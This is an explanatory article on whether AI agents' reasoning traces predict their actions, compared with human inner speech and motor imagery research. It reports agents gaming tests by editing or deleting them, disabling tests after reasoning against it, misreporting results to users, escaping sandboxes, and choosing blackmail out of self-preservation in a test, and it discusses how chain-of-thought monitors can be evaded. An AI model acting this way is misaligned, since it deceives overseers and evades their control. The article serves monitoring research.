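# Does an AI agent's internal reasoning predict what it will do? Evidence from human rehearsal and from reasoning traces

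## Reasoning traces, actions and the human cases they are compared with

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out some of what the model writes. A coding agent, for instance, can open and change files and run programs on a user's computer. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought (CoT). Developers read it, mostly with the help of other AI models, to catch harmful actions before they happen.

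Predicting an agent's actions from its reasoning trace requires an assumption about how thinking of an act relates to performing it. Agents often consider acts in their traces that they never carry out, so a reader has to judge which ones they will perform. People also rehearse sentences they never speak and movements they never make, and psychologists and neuroscientists have directly compared rehearsed acts with performed ones. This research is a starting point for studying AI agents, though whether the findings carry over is open to argument.

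### How an agent runs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens it has received so far. The software then samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each token the model produces therefore becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

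*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this process becomes an agent, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then samples tokens until it has produced either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run something, such as the command that prints a file. If it produces a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

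In Codex, the server returns the reasoning and the tool call as separate items with different labels, and the software executes only the call. Both items go into the next prompt, so the model still has its earlier reasoning when it chooses the next action.

An action is an output that takes effect outside the model, such as a tool call, a command or a move in a game. A command that deletes a file when sent in a tool call has no effect when it appears only in the reasoning.

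A little notation makes the relation between trace and action exact. Write x for the prompt, r for the trace and a for the action. Because the trace comes before the action, the probability of getting a particular trace and a particular action is a product:

P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

P(r | x) is the chance that the model writes trace r after prompt x, and P(a | x, r) is the chance that it takes action a after both. The trace is an input to the action, so it can influence the action but need not determine it. In an invented example, suppose that at the end of a trace the model decides to leave a file alone, but there is still a 3% chance that it makes a call that changes the file. Out of a hundred runs continued from that exact trace, about three will change the file. Someone who read only the trace could not tell which ones, because the text is the same in all hundred.

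### What the text does not record

A model does a large amount of arithmetic to choose each token, and none of it appears as text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called activations, and passes new ones to the next layer. Anyone who has the model can recompute the activations from the text, but interpreting them takes special tools.

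A model can work out only so much in this way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer can pass a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and reading it back in. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through written tokens at some point. The trace serves as working memory, like scrap paper in long division. They add that models learn from human text to use this memory much as people use language, so people can understand it by default.

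They caution that only some of the reasoning behind a hard task has to appear in the trace. Other parts, possibly including the incriminating part, can stay in the activations. Models can also do a growing amount of unwritten reasoning, which means solving problems inside the network without writing out any steps. Laboratories call this ability no-CoT capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested it by giving models mathematics problems to solve this way. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. Models in earlier tests had only solved problems that would take about six minutes.

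Training can also affect how much a trace reveals. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a model for a good final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Korbak and colleagues infer that a trace may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Traces could become less revealing if developers began to reward them for looking good, which Korbak and colleagues list among the ways that reading traces could stop working.

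Developers may hide a model's reasoning trace or show only a summary. In Bolin's example, Codex receives a short summary of the model's reasoning about adding a diagram to a file, along with an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, again partly encrypted. A user of Codex and a monitor inside OpenAI can therefore read quite different texts, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see full traces. Users could report problems they noticed, but showing them the traces might also push developers to train traces to look safe.

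### An agent with a failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates delivery dates. The user tells the agent not to change the project's tests, which are small programs that compare the function's output with an expected value. One test fails, and the agent notes in its trace that it could make the test pass by changing the expected value. That thought appears in the trace whether the agent then rejects the idea and keeps working on the function or opens the test file and changes the value.

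Agents do take this shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and they built a benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, to measure how often such things happen. They altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 5 where the right answer was 4. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent can pass such a task only by disobeying, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one set. On another set, a stricter prompt reduced its pass rate from 92% to 1%.

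Those figures describe models from 2025, on tasks that no agent could pass honestly. More recently, the security startup Gray Swan has run agents through 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which counts how often they cheat. In a report from November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The tasks differ too much to compare this percentage with the earlier figures, but agents clearly still cheat.

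Sessions with real users show that an agent can reason against an action and then take it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of them, and severe cases of evading oversight in about as many. In some cases, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them. In another session, an agent converting a set of tests removed one that kept failing. Its reasoning mentioned the removal, but its summary for the user presented the tests as converted.

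Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. The edit in this example, changing one number in a file, takes so little reasoning that an agent could make it without mentioning it in the trace. If the trace does give warning, it is because the agent tends to write such things down, and the next round of training can change that tendency.

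### Rehearsal in people

Covert rehearsal means going through an act in thought without performing it.

Inner speech is saying words silently in one's mind. People use it when they repeat a phone number to themselves or try out a sentence before a difficult conversation. It is the human activity that most resembles a reasoning trace, because both consist of words, although nobody else can read a person's inner speech.

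Motor imagery is imagining a bodily movement without making it, as when a tennis player mentally goes through a serve while sitting still. *Imagining the way forward* (Hurst and Boe, 2022) reviews five theories of how it works. According to one, known as functional equivalence, imagining and executing a movement use the same processes up to the point of execution. According to a rival theory, the two diverge earlier, as soon as planning ends.

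An efference copy is an internal copy of a motor command. The brain uses it to predict the sensations the movement will cause, and researchers often call this prediction corollary discharge. According to one theory in Hurst and Boe's review, the experience of motor imagery consists of such predictions, which the brain produces while holding back the movement.

In these terms, an agent that writes about editing the test but doesn't edit it has done something like covert rehearsal, and an agent that issues the tool call has executed the act. The comparison is loose, since an agent has no muscles to keep still. But the same network produces an agent's reasoning and its tool calls by the same sampling procedure, whereas theories of motor imagery disagree about how much of a mechanism imagined and real movements share. This shared process doesn't imply that the reasoning predicts the tool calls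 well.

### Why developers need to know

The question for both people and AI agents is when thinking about an action without yet taking it predicts what they will do. "Predicts" could mean that a reasoning trace makes an action easier to forecast, helps cause it, or contains the real reasons for it, and one of these can be true without the others.

Developers need an answer because they have built safeguards that rely on traces. A monitor is a person or a model that reads an agent's trace, its actions or both to detect misbehaviour. Typically, one leading AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly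 as how well people can tell, from any available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that begins with probes that read activations. These are followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The system is meant to allow intervention before an incident escalates. Reasoning traces are appealing for this purpose because the agent writes them before it acts.

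An incident in July 2026 illustrates how much that head start could matter. Agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its trace monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the event, of how well its tool would have worked. In the experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces also outperform monitors that see only actions. But the advantage may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the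 researchers had expected.

The agent with the failing test wrote a sentence about changing the expected value. A monitor that flags every such sentence will interrupt agents that considered the shortcut and rejected it, as the user wanted. But a monitor that ignores these sentences whenever a rejection follows will miss agents like the ones in Zhang's sessions that wrote the rejection and disabled the tests anyway. A sensible rule depends on how often agents make the edits they consider, and how much a written rejection lowers that likelihood.

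## Three ways a thought can be faithful to an action

Researchers usually ask whether a reasoning trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that the field had no consistent formal definition of the term. The term is also too broad for predicting what an agent will do next, because it covers forecasting an action, causing it and giving the real reasons for it, which each need their own definition.

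### Predictive traces

A trace is predictive if it makes the action easier to forecast than the prompt alone does. Information theory supplies an exact measure. Write X for the prompt, Z for the trace and A for the action, each treated as something that varies from run to run. (The x, r and a used earlier are particular values of them.) The entropy H(A | X) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who has read the prompt. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(A | X, Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the trace as well. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

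I(A; Z | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, Z)

A trace is predictive when this quantity is above zero.

Take the agent with the failing test, and suppose that 20% of its traces conclude "edit the test" and that it goes on to edit the test in 90% of those runs. The other 80% conclude "fix the code", but in 2.5% of those runs it edits the test anyway. Overall, the agent edits the test in 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.20 of runs. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

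H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Someone who has read only the prompt therefore faces H(0.20) ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty. After an "edit the test" conclusion, it is H(0.90) ≈ 0.47 bits, and after "fix the code" it is H(0.025) ≈ 0.17 bits. The average, weighted by how often each conclusion occurs, is about 0.23 bits. Reading the trace therefore removes about 0.49 bits on average, roughly two thirds of the original uncertainty.

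In this example the information also improves a yes-or-no guess. A reader who sees only the prompt does best by always guessing "no edit", which is right 80% of the time, while a reader who goes by the trace's conclusion is right 96% of the time. But information doesn't always improve the guess. If a third of the traces led to an edit 40% of the time and the rest led to one 10% of the time, the trace would supply about 0.09 bits, and "no edit" would still be the best guess after every trace. The information may also be about something other than the edit decision, such as which variable names the agent will use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can gain from a trace only if the trace carries information about the output, and that such information doesn't guarantee a gain.

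This calculation doesn't measure whether the trace causes the action. Suppose the agent chooses its action before it starts writing, and the trace only comments on that choice. The percentages and the 0.49 bits could all stay the same, but rewriting the trace would no longer change what the agent does. Anwar and colleagues likewise note that the quantity can be positive when the trace is a post-hoc explanation.

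For a language model, this needs a qualification. If every run starts from exactly the same prompt, the network starts every trace in the same state, and runs can differ only through the tokens that the software samples. A trace that had no influence on the action would then carry no information about it, because the agent would edit the test in 20% of runs whatever the trace contained. A pure commentary can be informative only if something else varies between runs and is missing from the reader's X. The runs might come from a hundred projects that look alike to the monitor but differ in some detail that determines the choice. Or the reader may see only a summary of the trace, as users of Codex do. The summary could predict the next command well, even though altering the user's copy would not affect that command. People never begin two deliberations in the same state, so something an observer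 cannot see always varies between them.

### Causal traces

A trace is causal if changing it would change the action. That the agent writes the trace first doesn't establish this, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The test is an intervention: keep the prompt and the model fixed, put a different trace r′ in place of r, and compare

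P(a | x, r) with P(a | x, r′)

It is easy to test whether a language model's trace affects its action, because a researcher can replace the trace with any text and let the model continue from there. Observing the model without changing its trace gives weaker evidence. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that navigate from images, explains that comparing models trained with and without traces cannot show whether the trace causes the decision, because the two may go together only because the same training shaped both.

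Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning traces of a 2023 model that answered multiple-choice questions. They cut the trace off after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced all of it with dots. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

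Researchers have since swapped agents' reasoning traces. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) built pairs of histories that differed in whether a log file was locked, and asked small Qwen models for the next command. Agents using their own reasoning never moved a locked file. When the researchers pasted in the reasoning written for the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 39 of the hundred-odd pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the outcome in at most two pairs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) transplanted the opening of a trace from one decision into another that had ended in a different action. Forced to choose at that point, the model gave the action from the transplanted trace's decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action originally taken under the prompt less than 0.17.

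Some traces hardly affect what the agent does. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) covers a robot-control model that writes a short text before each batch of movements. The researchers inverted statements in the text (changing "grasp" to "release", for instance), replaced the text with gibberish, or removed it. Over 100 simulated episodes, they detected no change in the robot's success rate, though they could not rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Inverting the chosen action did alter 18.8% of the batches of movements, but gibberish altered more. The text therefore influenced the movements somewhat, but apparently not through its meaning.

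A researcher also has to choose the replacement text with care. If a model turns right after reading "turn right" in a pasted trace, it may only be copying the words. The navigation study addressed this by using wrong traces that still fitted the scene. A null result can also mislead. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the traces of models that were about to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models went through with the blackmail. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. The robot study relied on edited text, which may partly explain its null result.

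Interventions measure rates over many runs, so they cannot show what caused the action in a single run, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the rate of edits from 20% to 5%, the sentence matters, but no one can tell which of the original edits would have happened without it.

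### Disclosing traces

A trace is disclosing if it includes the factors that influenced the agent's choice. To check this, we can change the prompt, see whether the agent's behavior changes, and then read the trace. Suppose the agent edits the test far more often when the user mentions that the software ships tonight. The deadline then influenced the choice, so a disclosing trace must include it.

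A trace can be unfaithful because it includes a reason that made no difference to the action. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these sentences, let the model continue, and repeated this whenever the idea came back. The idea disappeared after one to four attempts, but this barely affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect on that choice.

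The more familiar failure is omission. Researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and find that the model switches to B without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether the trace still plays a part in the switch. They took traces written in response to hinted questions and pasted them under the same questions without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so part of the hint's effect came through the traces even though they didn't mention it. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test on traces they had checked by hand and found that the effect built up sentence by sentence. In their wider set of traces, the hint also reduced the model's use of "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, by 30%.

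These traces were causal without being disclosing. Bürger and colleagues found a starker case in medical diagnosis. They selected patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without writing a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the traces almost never mentioned that influence. (How to score such omissions is a matter for the discussion of what written reasoning leaves out.)

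### One relation without the others

Three invented variations on the failing test separate the relations completely.

Suppose that, across many similar projects, the wording of an error message determines whether the agent edits the test. The agent says in its trace that it will make the edit, and gives a justification about rounding. The trace is predictive, because a monitor that doesn't take the error message into account can forecast the edit from it. But removing the trace would not prevent the edit, and the trace doesn't mention the wording of the error message.

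Suppose the agent always decides to fix the code, and always does. Its trace adds zero bits of information about the action, because the action was already certain from the prompt. But if a researcher swapped in a trace ending in "edit the test", the agent would do so. The trace is therefore causal without being predictive. If the user's ban on changing tests is what keeps the agent from editing them, and the trace never mentions the ban, then the trace isn't disclosing either.

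Finally, suppose the user orders the agent to update the expected value. The agent writes that it is doing so because the user asked, and it would have done the same without writing a trace. The trace gives the true reason, but it doesn't affect the action or help a forecaster who has already read the order.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, also divide faithfulness into three logically independent properties. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if perturbing the trace changes the answer. Sufficiency differs from prediction as defined here because it doesn't subtract what the prompt already reveals. Completeness differs from disclosure because a trace can be complete without mentioning a hint in the prompt, provided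 the hint affected the answer only by changing the written reasoning.

Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. When the researchers blocked the models' access to the trace, the answers of the model that acknowledged the hint more often shifted less. They treat this as a flaw in using blocked access to measure whether the trace is necessary. It may be one, but if disclosure and causation are independent, as their own account implies, a model that discloses more need not depend more on its trace.

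### Plausible, legible and valid traces

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing it with faithfulness. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's output, but instead highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and do better at their task, although every explanation would be false. In the terms used here, the highlighting is predictive of whether the output is correct, but it discloses nothing about what produced that output.

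Legibility is whether a reader can understand the text. Suppose the agent replaced its two conclusions with code words, writing "blue" for editing the test and "green" for fixing the code. The trace would still supply 0.49 bits, but a monitor that didn't know what the words meant could not use them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same measure of information as a training target, distinguishes three problems: the trace lacks the needed information, the trace is hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text.

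A trace is logically valid if its conclusion follows from the written steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include soundness, a broader form of validity, among four criteria for a faithful explanation. They call the four jointly necessary but also say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second statement is better, since an accurate record of bad reasoning has to contain the bad reasoning. A trace can also contain an error that the model never acted on. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The correct final answer must have come from something other than the written calculation.

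### Three hard cases

An agent may consider an action and reject it. Suppose that half of the "fix the code" traces in the example mention changing the expected value and then dismiss the idea, and that 4% of these runs still end in that edit, against 1% of the runs in which the idea never comes up. A written rejection is then reassuring relative to the overall rate of 20%, but a mild warning relative to a trace that never raises the idea. To use this information, a monitor must recognise the passage as a rejection. In the poker study *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), a simple text parser often mistook an option the agent had mentioned in passing for its decision. Testing whether the rejected thought helps cause the occasional edit requires removing the thought, continuing the run many times and checking that the idea doesn't return.

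A trace and an action may also share a cause. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small chat models on questions with two possible answers. On most kinds of question, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from the model's activations before the model wrote any reasoning. The classifier did worse on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most. Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. Often both the answer and the reasoning changed, and one model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

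The content of the trace could still affect the answer, however. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It changed more often when they substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer. On questions about anachronisms, which the models could answer without a trace, this substitution changed the answer more than half the time for every model. A claim that a trace is causal should therefore specify whether the trace was removed, which tests whether the model needs it, or replaced, which tests whether other text could redirect the model.

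A similar ambiguity can arise partway through a trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the final answer could be recovered from a model's activations well before a monitor could identify it in the text. On harder science questions, the answer became recoverable from both at nearly the same pace. Finding the answer early in the activations suggests that the later reasoning is commentary, but doesn't prove it, because contrary text might still have changed the answer.

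Finally, an agent may reason badly and then do what it concluded. An agent in Wang's study restated a rule under which it should raise, concluded that it should only call, and called. A reader could have predicted the call from the stated conclusion, but not by applying the rule. We would need to swap in a different conclusion to find out whether the stated one caused the action. The rule cannot have been the whole reason for the choice, since it favored raising.

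## Efference copies: what the internal prediction is a prediction of

Reasoning traces can help forecast an agent's actions. The human brain also makes predictions about actions, apparently even those a person only rehearses. This might suggest that a rehearsed act is already on its way to being carried out, but whether it is depends on what the brain predicts.

### From command to sensation

When you press your right index finger against your left one, motor areas in your brain send a command to the muscles. They also send a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to a forward model, a mechanism that has learned how your body responds to commands. The forward model uses the copy to predict where your finger will end up and what you will feel. Your brain then compares the actual touch with the prediction and damps its response to the part it predicted. According to Kilteni, Andersson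 and colleagues (*Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, 2018), this is why your own touch feels weaker than an equally strong touch from another person or a robot.

In symbols, let c be the command and b the current state of the body. The forward model f computes a predicted sensation:

ŝ = f(c, b)

If s is the sensation that actually arrives, the brain responds mainly to the difference, s − ŝ.

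The idea goes back to two studies from 1950. When a hoverfly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes, but the fly doesn't try to correct for this as it would if the scene itself had moved. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted flies' heads upside down and fixed them there, which reversed the direction of the sweep. Once these flies began to turn, they kept circling. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt explained this with an efference copy. Normally the expected sweep, ŝ, cancels the real one, s, but in the altered flies s equaled −ŝ, so the difference s − ŝ was −2ŝ instead of zero. Roger Sperry saw similar circling in fish after surgically rotating their eyes. He proposed much the same explanation and introduced the term corollary discharge.

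### A syllable in the head and a syllable in the headphones

Inner speech makes no sound, so a prediction has no sensation to damp. In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) therefore played a sound while people used inner speech. Their 42 participants watched a line move across a screen for 3.75 seconds until it met a fixed line. At that moment, headphones played a man's voice saying either "ba" or "bi", and the participants silently produced one of these syllables without moving their mouths. In other blocks of trials they only listened. Scalp electrodes recorded the N1, a dip in voltage that peaks about a tenth of a second after a sound and is deeper for louder sounds.

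The N1 was about 0.9 microvolts smaller when the inner syllable matched the audible one than when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.6). When the syllables didn't match, the N1 wasn't detectably different from when people just listened. The brain therefore responded to the audible syllable as if it were softer, but only when it matched the inner one.

Whitford, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, repeated the experiment with 129 new participants and found the same pattern, but the gap between matching and mismatching syllables was smaller, at about 0.4 microvolts. Part of the decrease may come from a change in electrode placement. Pandemic rules required participants to wear masks, so the researchers measured voltages relative to electrodes behind the ears instead of one on the nose.

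Timing matters as well as content. Jack, Le Pelley and colleagues (2019), in *Inner speech is accompanied by a temporally-precise and content-specific corollary discharge*, found no reduction when the audible syllable came 300 milliseconds before or after the inner one.

The evidence is mixed on whether the corollary discharge carries information about the loudness of inner speech. Berryman and colleagues (2025) looked for it with the same kind of recording and did not find it. But *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, a brain-imaging study, found that loud inner speech activated an area involved in speaking aloud more than soft inner speech did, and interprets this as a sign of a stronger corollary discharge. Both results can be right, because the imaging study measured activity in a motor area rather than the damping of a sound.

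*Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech* (Scott, 2013) tested what people hear instead of recording their brains. Hearing one speech sound can change how people perceive the next. This effect weakened when participants imagined a sound that matched the first one. Scott proposes that the voice people hear in their heads is itself the corollary discharge. If so, people using inner speech hear a prediction of how the words would sound if they said them aloud.

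### An imagined press

Kilteni and colleagues looked for the same effect in touch. A motor pressed a probe onto each participant's left index finger for three seconds, with a force of 1 to 3 newtons. Meanwhile, the participant pressed a sensor just above that finger with the right index finger, imagined pressing it, or relaxed. The participant then used a slider to reproduce the force they had felt on the left finger.

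The twelve participants set the slider to an average of 2.09 newtons after relaxing, 1.90 after pressing and 1.91 after imagining a press. Imagining the press therefore weakened the felt touch about as much as pressing did. Electrodes on the right hand recorded no more muscle activity during imagining than during rest. With so few participants, the true difference between pressing and imagining could still be as large as about 0.15 newtons, which is most of the 0.19-newton effect of pressing.

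In a second experiment, the researchers moved the sensor 25 centimetres to the side, where pressing it would not feel like touching one's own finger. With the sensor there, neither real nor imagined pressing made the touch feel weaker. The effect also disappeared in a third experiment, when participants imagined the press five seconds before the touch. Both results are evidence against the idea that imagining the press just distracts people from what they feel, since participants found the imagery about equally vivid and difficult at either distance.

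### Attention, expectation and a stranger's voice

All the reviewers of the 2017 inner speech study, whose comments eLife published with the replies, objected that participants listened passively in separate blocks of trials. People who are only listening may pay less attention than people with a task, which could affect the N1. Whitford and colleagues replied that matching and mismatching trials occurred in random order within the same blocks. A participant silently saying "ba" could not know which sound was coming, so attention beforehand could not have differed between the two. This is a good answer for the comparison between matching and mismatching syllables, but the comparison with passive listening remains open to the objection, as the published paper acknowledges.

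The reviewers also asked about activity before the sound, so Whitford and colleagues reanalysed their recordings. They found that the voltage in the inner-speech trials began to drift away from that in the listening trials about 1.1 seconds before the sound. A similar drift precedes overt speech, so this one could reflect preparation to speak, or it could reflect waiting for a cue. Filtering it out did not change the N1 result. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* (Chung, Jack and colleagues, 2023) found a drift even when participants only listened, which makes it a doubtful sign of preparation to speak.

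Another comment was that if the brain predicts the sound of one's own voice, it is unclear why a stranger's "ba" should match. Whitford and colleagues suggested that the match is a matter of degree, with a stranger's "ba" closer to one's own "ba" than to one's own "bi". They ran a version in which 30 people said the syllables aloud, and the N1 was again smaller for matching syllables than for mismatching ones. But it was smallest when people only listened, the opposite of what studies of overt speech usually find, perhaps because the loud, unfamiliar voice differed from the quiet, familiar one that participants expected to hear. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

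Patel (2022) proposed that inner speech might not be involved. Being told to think "ba" could lead people to expect to hear "ba", and expected sounds can produce a smaller N1. *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* (Whitford, Godwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 people, who saw a syllable on a screen and were asked to remember it without saying it silently. The N1 did not differ significantly between matching and mismatching sounds. The researchers estimated a probability of about 3% that the effect was at least half as large as the one from 2025. However, these participants never did the inner-speech task, and nobody asked them what they expected to hear, so the test may not have created the expectation Patel proposed.

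Whitford and colleagues also report that their group has found the inner-speech effect in five separate samples. An earlier study by Tian and Poeppel (2013) found no difference between matching and mismatching sounds, but its participants could produce the inner syllable at any point in a 2.4-second window. That null result is not surprising, because the timing has to be precise. On balance, a corollary discharge is the best explanation of the damping, although the researchers in these studies only inferred it from the damping.

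### What would follow if the command went out

The forward model answers a conditional question: if this command goes out, what will the person sense? Forecasting an action requires the answer to a different question, namely how likely the command is to go out. In terms of probabilities, the forward model deals with

P(s | c is executed)

while a forecaster needs

P(c is executed | c is rehearsed)

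A prediction of how an action would feel can be accurate even when the probability of taking that action is close to zero. Someone might predict exactly how cold a lake would feel if they jumped in, and have no intention of jumping.

In Kilteni and colleagues' experiment, participants who pressed the sensor did so on every trial, while those who imagined pressing it were instructed not to press at all. The touch felt about 0.19 newtons weaker when they pressed and 0.18 newtons weaker when they imagined pressing, so one could not tell from the reduction alone whether the finger had moved.

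Bayes' rule shows what this means for a forecast. To update the odds that a person will perform an act, we multiply them by the ratio

P(prediction present | act performed) / P(prediction present | act only rehearsed)

If the prediction is equally likely whether or not the person goes on to say the sentence aloud, the likelihood ratio is 1, and detecting the prediction doesn't change the odds of speech. Suppose someone says aloud one in ten of the sentences they rehearse. If a scanner detected the corollary discharge for a rehearsed sentence, the chance that they would say it aloud would still be one in ten.

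Other experiments on touch also indicate that the prediction depends on the command. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* describes earlier studies in which people moved one hand towards the other. A touch delivered to the waiting hand still felt weaker when they expected their hands to meet but missed, but not when they deliberately stopped short. Stopping short takes a different command, whose consequences don't include touching the other hand, so the second result doesn't show that the prediction tracks what people are really going to do. People who imagine a full press get the prediction for one, even though they intend to keep still.

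The corollary discharge carries information about which act a person is rehearsing, and when. If we detected one for "ba", we could reasonably guess that the person would say "ba" rather than "bi" if they spoke at that moment, but we would not know whether they would speak.

In ordinary life, rehearsing a sentence could be evidence that a person will say it, because people often rehearse what they are about to say. Similarly, a coding agent that mentions a forbidden edit may be more likely to make it than one that never considers it. In these experiments, rehearsal could not reveal participants' own choices because the researchers told them whether to move. But even in ordinary life, the evidence comes from people's habit of rehearsing what they later do, and measuring the strength of that habit requires a record of what they go on to do, which the forward model's prediction does not provide.

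Given the damping, inner and overt speech probably share some predictive processes, as do imagined and real presses. The overlap may well be incomplete, since inner speech does not typically activate the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. Whether someone carries out a rehearsed act also depends on processes such as inhibition, which a forward model does not explain.

### A word placed in a model's mouth

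Comparing predictions with sensations may also help people recognise their own actions. *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech* describes a long-standing theory that some people with schizophrenia hear voices because this mechanism fails and they mistake their own thoughts for someone else's speech.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether language models can make a similar judgement. The researchers wrote part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling, and included a word that didn't fit, such as "bread". When they then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it typically replied that the word was an accident.

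*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports a version of the test in which the researchers changed the model's activations. Researchers can obtain a pattern of activations that represents a concept by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. When they added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled word, the model accepted the word as intentional, but adding the pattern after the word did not have this effect. The visible text was the same, so the judgement must have depended partly on the model's internal state before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the effect most strongly.

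The study's explanation is that the model estimates how likely it would have been to produce the word, given what came before. This resembles the comparison in the human loop because an earlier internal state helps determine whether an output counts as the model's own. But the judgement isn't reliable, since injecting the pattern led the model to claim a word that someone else had written.

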